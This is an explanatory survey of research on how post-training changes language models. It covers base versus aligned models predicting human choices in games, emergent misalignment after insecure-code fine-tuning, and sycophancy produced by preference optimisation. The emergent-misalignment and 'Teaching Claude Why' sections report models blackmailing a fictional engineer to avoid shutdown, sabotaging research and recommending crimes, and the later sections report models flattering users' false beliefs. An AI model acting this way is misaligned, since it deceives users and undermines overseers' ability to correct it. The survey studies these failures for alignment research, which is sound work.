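Text also contains a great deal about how people treat each other. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict this. (They are a different team from the Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia who studied sycophancy.) They compared 120 pairs of models from 23 families. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, which the researchers call "aligned". The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of games:

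- *Bargaining.* Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. The person accepts or rejects each offer.
- *Persuasion.* Over 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale sends messages about a product of high or low quality. The person is always the buyer and decides whether to buy.
- *Negotiation.* A buyer and a seller exchange price proposals. The person accepts, rejects or leaves to deal with somebody else.
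- *Repeated matrix games.* In these, 195 people played ten rounds each of two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to coordinate but prefer different options.

The opponents were language models or strategies derived from a language model. Players of the first three games saw only a name such as "Alice", while players of the matrix games knew they might face an artificial agent.

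For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the person's role and the history of the game, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They calculated the correlation between these probabilities and what people had done. They dropped a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. This left 235 of 480 comparisons, and the base model predicted better in 213 of them. Without any filter, the base model predicted better in 380 of all 480.

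| Setting | Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | about 93,000 | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, 28 to 31 people each | 28 | 62 |

Some of the differences were large. In bargaining, the correlation with people's choices was 0.35 for the base version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and −0.36 for the post-trained version, which tended to accept offers that people tended to refuse. But even the best base models reached correlations of only about 0.5, so they failed to predict much of what people did.

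The format of the prompt could have distorted the comparison. Post-trained models normally receive text divided into turns between a user and an assistant, while base models normally receive plain text, and the main test gave each model its usual format. When both received plain text, base models won by 5.0 to 1. When both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on, base models won by 5.3 to 1. The researchers also tried different wordings in bargaining and negotiation. Across the ten wordings that produced enough usable answers, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. When the researchers told the models outright to predict what a participant had decided, the post-trained ones still lost by 105 to 3.

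### Where post-trained models predicted better

The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot matrix games, where people make one decision and never meet the opponent again. They won by 2.2 to 1 on lotteries, where a person chooses between two gambles.

The longer games showed a similar pattern at the start. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, post-trained models won by 61 to 32, but from the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4. Post-trained models were also slightly ahead in the first round of persuasion and negotiation, but chance could explain those margins.

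The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the main result. In the per-model figures for one-shot games, no correlation with human choices exceeds 0.16, well below the 0.3 that the researchers required in the longer games, so post-trained models may have done better mostly because their predictions were slightly less uninformative. The correlations are much higher for lotteries, but the post-trained models' advantage is uneven. The base model did better in 12 of the 16 pairs of Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters.

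### From what people do to what people endorse

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models' answers away from what people do and toward what people endorse. Annotators reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. After several rounds against the same opponent, people often retaliate or hold a grudge, which annotators would be less likely to approve, so post-training makes models worse at predicting their behavior. In a single simple decision, people behave more as theory recommends, so the same shift improves prediction. They also argue that if post-training had merely damaged the models, the models would have predicted worse everywhere.

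This explanation fits the mathematics of preference optimization. In the earlier example of the convenient lie, preference optimization at β = 1 made the model more honest than the people it had learned from. The added honesty made it worse at predicting what they write, which raised its imitation loss from 0.67 to 1.11.

But the study did not measure endorsement, because nobody asked annotators which moves they approved of. For the one-shot games, the researchers measured how close models' predictions were to the Nash equilibrium, a standard of self-interested rationality in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which annotators would probably not call cooperative or fair.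 Norms of self-interested rationality can therefore conflict with moral norms, and the results do not show that models moved toward the moral ones.

The study also does not isolate the effect of preference comparisons. The post-trained models had typically gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, so the example answers used in fine-tuning might have caused much of the shift on their own. Separating the effects would require testing each model after pretraining, after fine-tuning and after preference optimization.

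### Separating preference from imitation

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, isolated the effect of preferences by keeping the text the same. They used answers that people had written and voted on at Stack Exchange and a Reddit forum. They trained one copy of a model to imitate all answers to a question equally. For other copies, they weighted each answer in proportion to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the answer's standardized vote score, so a positive λ favored popular answers and a negative λ favored unpopular ones.

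For both models and both datasets, favoring popular answers made the models better at telling which of two new answers people preferred, but worse at predicting human answers in general. Favoring unpopular answers also made these predictions worse, as did randomly shuffling the weights in all forty runs. Yuan and colleagues also fitted a model to the human answers and then applied DPO to pairs of those same answers. In all four settings, DPO moved the model's generated text away from what people write.

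So preferences alone can make a model less like the people it learned from, even if people wrote all the data. The random weights complicate the account based on endorsement, because they reduced the fit without favoring anything people endorse. The same cause could explain some of the loss in the games, but probably not all of it, since a correlation as negative as Llama 3's suggests that the model had learned a different pattern of choices. The experiment concerned forum answers, and it is unclear how far it applies to moral conduct.

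*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) supports the general finding with a much larger comparison. The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Post-trained models predicted the responses less well than base models in almost every direct comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but for instruction-trained Qwen models the gap grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Greater certainty alone would not explain the gap, because post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's answers less often than base models' did.

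They found the loss in every domain they examined, which seems to conflict with the reversal on lotteries. But the measures differ, because Binz and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to each response, which penalizes overconfidence, while a correlation largely ignores it. How much people disagree may also matter. In *SimBench* (2025), base models were generally more accurate on questions that divided people, and instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agreed.

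Further training can make a model better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that researchers had fine-tuned on earlier psychology experiments. The fine-tuning, which again trained the model on what people do, improved its predictions of behavior in new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations.

### Predicting conduct and adopting it

A model can predict retaliation well without being disposed to retaliate. *BehaviorBench* (2026) treats predicting a person's behavior and making one's own decisions as separate tasks. It tests decision-making with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 36 should pick 24, so the decision depends on the prediction but differs from it.

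The distinction between predicting behavior and producing it is less clear for a base model. If a prompt puts the model in the place of an angry player, the move it predicts for that player is also the move it will make when it generates text. A different prompt would lead to a different pattern of behavior, and post-training changes which patterns the model follows when it answers as an assistant.

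Shapira and colleagues measured only how well models predict people's play and never had the models play for themselves. They note that a model that played the equilibrium would predict actual people poorly. Their results therefore cannot show that base models are more vindictive than post-trained ones. The results also do not show whether a model's later choices, or the scores of a reward model built from it, reflect values in the text it imitated.

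The results support the view that models gain some knowledge from imitation of how people respond to the way others treat them. Reciprocity and retaliation have the best support, because both depend on what the other player has already done. Base models lost by 12 to 20 in the first three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma but won by 93 to 23 in rounds four to seven. The researchers do not know whether this later advantage comes from a better model of the opponent, better use of the history or the unfamiliarity of long games, so the link to retaliation in particular is an inference.

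The evidence on bluffing is weaker because people played only the buyer in the persuasion games, so the models predicted how people respond to a possible bluff, not the bluff itself. Base models won 29 to 2 when the seller knew the product's quality and 32 to 14 when the seller didn't. This suggests they had learned something about when people trust someone who has a reason to mislead them.

An adviser can use such knowledge of people's reactions to help or to manipulate. Someone deciding whether to confess to reading a partner's messages needs advice that anticipates anger, suspicion and perhaps snooping in return. A manipulator trying to avoid getting caught would need to anticipate the same reactions.

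## What models learn from example answers chosen for fine-tuning

Web text contains many kinds of speakers, but the example answers in supervised fine-tuning all represent one speaker, the assistant. Developers choose who writes these answers and which ones to use.

### How best behavior enters the data

When hiring contractors for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI graded candidates' sample answers. They also looked for candidates who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Once hired, contractors could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The contractors' answers therefore reflect the researchers' judgment as well as their own.

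Contractors also have nothing at stake, since they can advise an imaginary stranger to confess to a partner without having to face that partner themselves.

Few of the InstructGPT demonstrations dealt with ethics directly. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts, and customers supplied the other 1,430. By OpenAI's labels, only 0.3% of these prompts asked for a moral judgment, which would be about 40. The median answer to a contractor-written prompt was only 18 tokens long. Of the prompts used for rankings, which came mostly from customers, 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. Anything the model learned about ethics from demonstrations therefore probably came mostly from how contractors handled other subjects.

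### What demonstrations and rankings changed in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter models at each stage of training. The last column shows results for the final InstructGPT, which also continued training on pretraining text during RLHF so that it would not lose other skills.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | SFT and RLHF | SFT, RLHF and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
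| TruthfulQA: true answers | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Bias test (1 = no preference between groups) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

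Demonstrations nearly doubled the share of answers that were true but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. The model had mostly learned to avoid saying anything false. A large gain in informative answers came only with RLHF.

The toxicity scores come from an automatic classifier. Annotators also rated the SFT model the least toxic, but they rated its continuations the worst fit for the prompts, and the researchers suspected that it was writing very short or broken text. RLHF made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

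In the bias test, each model chose between sentences that differed only in the social group they mentioned. The SFT model had the strongest preferences. However, the score measures how certain a model is, whichever sentence it prefers, so a model that had become more confident would also look more biased.

The table does not isolate the effect of the rankings, because the models also differed in their earlier training. The SFT model was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the RLHF models started from a version trained for only two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

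### PALMS: eighty answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021) showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that a small number of examples can change the values a model expresses. Working at OpenAI, they chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. On relationships, for example, their position was that the model should oppose violations of trust but otherwise leave standards to the people involved.

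A professional writer then answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy were about broad subjects such as science and housing policy, and ten were about topics the model had handled badly. For those ten, the researchers gave the writer an outline. One of these questions was how to tell whether a spouse is cheating. The outline discouraged any advice that would foster "undue distrust, hurt, or anger", and the finished answer suggests that the couple first agree on what counts as cheating.

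Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on these answers. In case good prose alone made a difference, they also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They measured the effect in three ways:

- *Human ratings.* Raters who did not know which model had written an answer scored how well it matched the chosen position, from 1 to 5. There were 40 new questions, with three answers per model. For the largest model, the average over the eight topics rose from about 2.9 to 3.9. The rating rose most on human characteristics such as beauty (2.55 to 4.35) and least on terrorism (3.26 to 3.47).
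- *Toxicity scores.* The largest original model scored worst of all, and its fine-tuned version scored best. The control models fell in between.
- *Word associations.* The researchers looked for the most typical word each model used about a gender, religion or race. Many derogatory words disappeared, but some new biases appeared, and one of the smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

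The ratings measured agreement with the researchers' positions, not the quality of the advice. In reply to a child who described sexual abuse by a teacher, the largest fine-tuned model named the abuse and suggested people to tell. It also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice, which the researchers called actively harmful.

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a question in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was extrapolating from similar text in its pretraining data, and that fine-tuning could bring out nearly any position in this way. On that view, 80 answers are too few to teach a model an ethical outlook but enough to select one it learned in pretraining. The same process could pass on political leanings or sycophancy if the example answers contain them.

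### Emergent misalignment

Bad examples can also lead a model to imitate a particular kind of speaker. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

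Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. The misaligned share was 20% for eight selected questions, but only 6% for a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, the training examples presented nearly identical vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A natural explanation is that a text is evidence about its author. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably dishonest in other ways, but writing the same code for a class doesn't suggest dishonesty.

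Enkhbayar found that warning labels barely reduced the amount of insecure code a model wrote. This is compatible with Betley and colleagues' result, because they measured how a model answered unrelated questions rather than whether it copied the code. A legitimate purpose could change what a model infers about the speaker without stopping it from reproducing the code.

### Whether the model adopts a character

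*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the general form of this explanation. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, broke down models' internal activity and found several features of a "misaligned persona". One of these, a toxic persona feature, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. Fine-tuning misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features, which seem to protect against misalignment, weaken when a model becomes misaligned.

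Nadaf looked for the character before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and used the difference in the model's internal activity as the pattern for the character. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the character pattern to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

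That is strong evidence that the pattern matters, but blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The security-course control did not work as expected either. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Only a more sensitive measure, taken at the first step of training, showed the expected difference.

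Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model switches to an evil character. They fine-tuned six models on various harmful datasets and asked them 822 questions. The closer a question was to the training data, as measured inside the original model, the more evil the answer tended to be (the average correlation with distance was −0.73). Models that were simply told to be evil showed no such trend. Harmful advice also caused much less misalignment when the researchers rewrote it as program code with the same content.

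These results count against a complete change of character but are compatible with a partial one, since a model could express a character more strongly in situations like those where it learned that character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect varies across questions and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps to predict where it will appear. The best current explanation is probably that fine-tuning strengthens tendencies the model already has, mostly in situations that resemble the examples. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reason such narrow data can have such broad effects "remains contested", and the measured rates depend heavily on the judge and the threshold.

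Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant features back to pretraining. Of a million web documents, those most closely linked to the features contained stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as synthetic pairs of instructions and answers did. So a model may learn about villains from existing text without acting like one, and example answers seem to have more influence on how it behaves as an assistant. However, the test questions resembled the instruction format more closely than they resembled the documents, which could explain part of the difference.

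### Good conduct with and without reasons

Models can also generalize too narrowly from good examples. In earlier tests at Anthropic, Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. The tests instead gave the model tools, a goal and an incentive to act badly. The researchers think the model fell back in this unfamiliar setting on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do in such a story.

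As a first remedy, researchers generated scenarios similar to the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to do wrong. For a second dataset, they added instructions that encouraged ethical reflection while Claude wrote the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant also behaved well in these transcripts, but it more often explained its decision in terms of its values. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead, and the assistant gave advice.

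| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good conduct, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The rates are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. Results were similar when each dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the benefit of reasoning. The advice data also did best on a broader set of alignment tests, which is more impressive because the advice conversations looked least like the blackmail scenarios.

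But the experiment changed more than the reasons. The added instructions also asked for transparency, opposition to deception and deference to human decisions. In the crucial last step for the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, which could have improved the advice as well as the reasons. A cleaner test would keep the same actions and recommendations and delete only the explanations.

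Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closer to isolating the role of reasons by keeping the demonstrations the same. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents based the preferences on affordability, and the second's based them on American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Because the copies had learned different reasons for the same preferences, the first came to favor affordable art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

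The researchers then applied the method to scenarios in which a model could do harm to avoid being replaced. Documents explaining the principles, followed by example conversations, reduced misaligned behavior from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, example conversations that included the assistant's reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. But with much more fine-tuning data, the second model did about as well without the documents as with them.

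They also compared five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misaligned behavior. Explanations did more than extra rules to reduce how often models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harm. In the first Qwen model, this behavior fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

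Documents about principles usually also contain examples of conduct. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested how much these examples matter by replacing the demonstrations of certain principles with the same amount of description. The benefit for those principles shrank in both models tested. This is a problem for the most ambitious use of such documents, teaching good conduct in situations that nobody can demonstrate.

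## How comparisons can reward agreement over honesty

Someone who asks whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages often hopes to hear that it wasn't. Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer candidly, but later training on comparisons can undo this if judges prefer the answer the person hoped for. In the earlier example of the mediocre poem, judges preferred flattery in 60% of comparisons, and under strong optimization pressure the model flattered in 88% of its answers.

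That example had only two possible answers. A real model can agree with a user in many ways, and judges will like some of these better than an honest correction and others much less. Shapira and colleagues (the team that studied sycophancy, not the one that studied games) worked out when agreement increases in this more general case. They considered users who hold a false belief, such as that unused muscle turns into fat, and divided a model's possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct them.

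### When preference optimization increases agreement

Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Preference optimization multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and divides by $Z$, which is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers. The new share of agreeing answers is therefore the average of $A\,e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old share, which is the average of $A$, gives the covariance theorem:

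$$\text{new share} - \text{old share} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have high rewards. It has a simpler form if $p$ stands for the old share of agreeing answers, $m_1$ for the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing answers, and $m_0$ for the same average among correcting answers:

$$\text{new share} - \text{old share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

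In the poem example at β = 1, flattery starts at $p = 0.5$, with $m_1 = 1.5$, $m_0 = 1$ and $Z = 1.25$. It rises by 0.25 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.10, from 50% to 60%, as before.

Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the increase in flattery depends heavily on earlier training. If the model had started out flattering only 1% of users, the same rewards would have added about half a percentage point. Weak optimization adds little sycophancy to a model that is already firmly disposed to correct mistakes.

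When the pressure is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and whether the share of agreeing answers rises or falls depends only on the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. When the pressure is strong, the highest-reward answers matter most, and the direction can flip. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually tactful, have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.15. If they start as half of all answers, their share rises to 58% at β = 1 but falls to 26% at β = 2, because the few tactful corrections then outweigh all the other answers combined. Similarly, a few very flattering answers with high rewards could increase the share of agreeing answers even when corrections have the higher average.

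A similar formula holds for best-of-N sampling, where the change in agreement is $N$ times the covariance between $A$ and $U^{N-1}$. Here $U$ is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. With $N = 5$, $U^{N-1}$ is $0.5^4$, or about 0.06, for a median-scoring answer and 1 for the top answer. This formula describes the sampling exactly, whereas the covariance theorem holds only for the ideal result of preference optimization.

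### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

The reward gap has to come from the comparisons. Only *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, can tell a reward model whether agreement is better than correction. Shapira and colleagues summarize these pairs in a *mixed-pair bias statistic*:

$$B = \text{average over mixed pairs of}\;\; \log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}$$

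If the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges' choices perfectly, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. Weak optimization then increases agreement when $B$ is positive and reduces it when $B$ is negative.

$B$ can be negative even when judges usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild, and judges prefer each of these to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something dreadful, such as installing spyware on the partner's phone, and only 1% of judges prefer it. The agreeing answer then wins about 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the dreadful one, so $B$ is about −0.09, because the rare, near-unanimous rejection outweighs the many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however large the majority for agreement is.

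This offers limited reassurance because it concerns the average reward, and so applies only to weak optimization pressure. In the spyware example at β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to 57% under the exact formula. Optimization quickly removes the dreadful answers, and the mild ones that remain still receive higher rewards than corrections.

The link between $B$ and the reward gap can also fail when no single scale fits the judges' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is about 0.32 but the mean reward gap is slightly negative. They also prove that the link holds if the bias is large enough relative to the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

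A positive $B$ is a bias toward agreeing with the user, not toward one side of an issue. Judges could reward agreement both with users who call climate change a hoax and with users who exaggerate it, so a politically balanced dataset can still teach a reward model to favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges may choose the kinder answer even though they don't share the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. An annotator who has read a partner's messages might do the second. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that if shared beliefs are a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

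### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor a user's error. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

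Replies that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than truthful ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Truthful replies had the higher average reward on most prompts, so whether optimizing for reward helps or harms honesty depends on the question.

Shapira and colleagues had another model answer the same prompts and used best-of-N sampling to select from its answers. Sycophancy increased with N where the reward gap favored agreement and decreased where it favored correction. They also found that a fine-tuned model was more sycophantic after PPO than before.

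The two sets of replies may have differed in more than agreement. Replies written to support the user were probably also more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or positive tone, so part of the gap could reflect a preference for a warm style. Commercial developers also often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently. Every question had a known answer, so the 30% to 40% figure is weak evidence of how often rewards favor a user who is morally in the wrong.

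### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics suggests a remedy. A developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

If praise for the mediocre poem counts as agreement with a false belief, λ would be log 1.5, or about 0.41. This equals flattery's advantage in reward, so the model would still flatter 50% of the time at any β. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model ordinary training would have produced. In that sense, the penalty interferes as little as possible with the other effects of training. Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a version with one penalty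 for all prompts.

The weak point is whatever detects that an answer agrees with a false belief. People often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a model can endorse a belief through what it mentions, so subtle agreement is hard to tell from neutrality. Any detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit them, for instance by agreeing in a way that the detector classifies as balanced.

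Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who in 2024 reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal. The penalty also only stops sycophancy from growing and doesn't remove any the model learned earlier. For moral questions, somebody must also first decide which beliefs are false. A penalty would help with the question about the messages only if the developer had already concluded that the snooping was wrong.

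### Early evidence from Claude 2

Much of the early evidence on whether human judges prefer agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied assistants that are now several generations old. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these features predicted the human choice correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

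Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won a comparison, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote or collected 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison behind this often-quoted figure was uneven, because the correction gave no explanation and the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction,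 though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not expressed the misconceptions themselves, so those who chose the sycophantic answer were probably persuaded by it rather than flattered.

Optimization had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes about who had written a poem. These results fit the later theory, in which the same reward can increase agreement on some prompts and reduce it on others. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so comparisons cannot have been the only cause. Studies of saved checkpoints, such as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), are better suited to finding when the behavior first appears.

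### Tone and substance in personal advice

Misconceptions have a correct answer, but most requests for personal advice do not. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced a test called ELEPHANT for such cases. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the positive image of themselves that people try to maintain in company. A model can protect a user's face by reassuring them, by hedging, by recommending ways to cope instead of ways to change the situation, or by accepting a questionable premise. Eight language models did all of these more often than the people whose advice the researchers used for comparison:

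| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Advice limited to coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

To test whether comparisons reward these behaviors, Cheng and colleagues selected 1,404 personal advice queries from three preference datasets: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but the researchers found no difference in the other two behaviors.

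Judges rewarded a gentler tone, but there was no sign that they rewarded weaker advice. Yet the models also differed widely from people on the two behaviors that judges did not reward. Such preference data do not directly explain those differences, unless a reward model that learns to favor a gentle tone also learns to favor the softer advice that often comes with it. The test also counts reassurance as sycophantic whether or not the user deserved it, though reassurance may be the better answer for someone who is grieving.

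### Grading agreement by whether the user is right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2026) dealt with this problem by checking whether agreement was warranted. Its automatic grader first assesses each claim a user makes, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unsupported, then rates the model's answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the grader's judgment of whether the model had agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

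They ran the grader on three datasets of human comparisons to check how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
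| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Number of pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The differences between datasets are larger for some kinds of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
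| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When users of Chatbot Arena made a moral claim that the grader considered invalid, the more agreeable answer won far more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every combination with more than 100 comparisons, and a gap based on only 100 could easily be off by more than ten points.

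The stakes of the claim had no consistent effect either. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it stayed below 2 points.

The researchers attribute part of the contrast to what each project asked its judges to do. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users on answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Chatbot Arena also comes closest to the situation where Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias, because its voters are the users themselves. The large gap on invalid moral claims fits their conjecture, but this evidence is only suggestive because the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and the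 models that wrote the answers.

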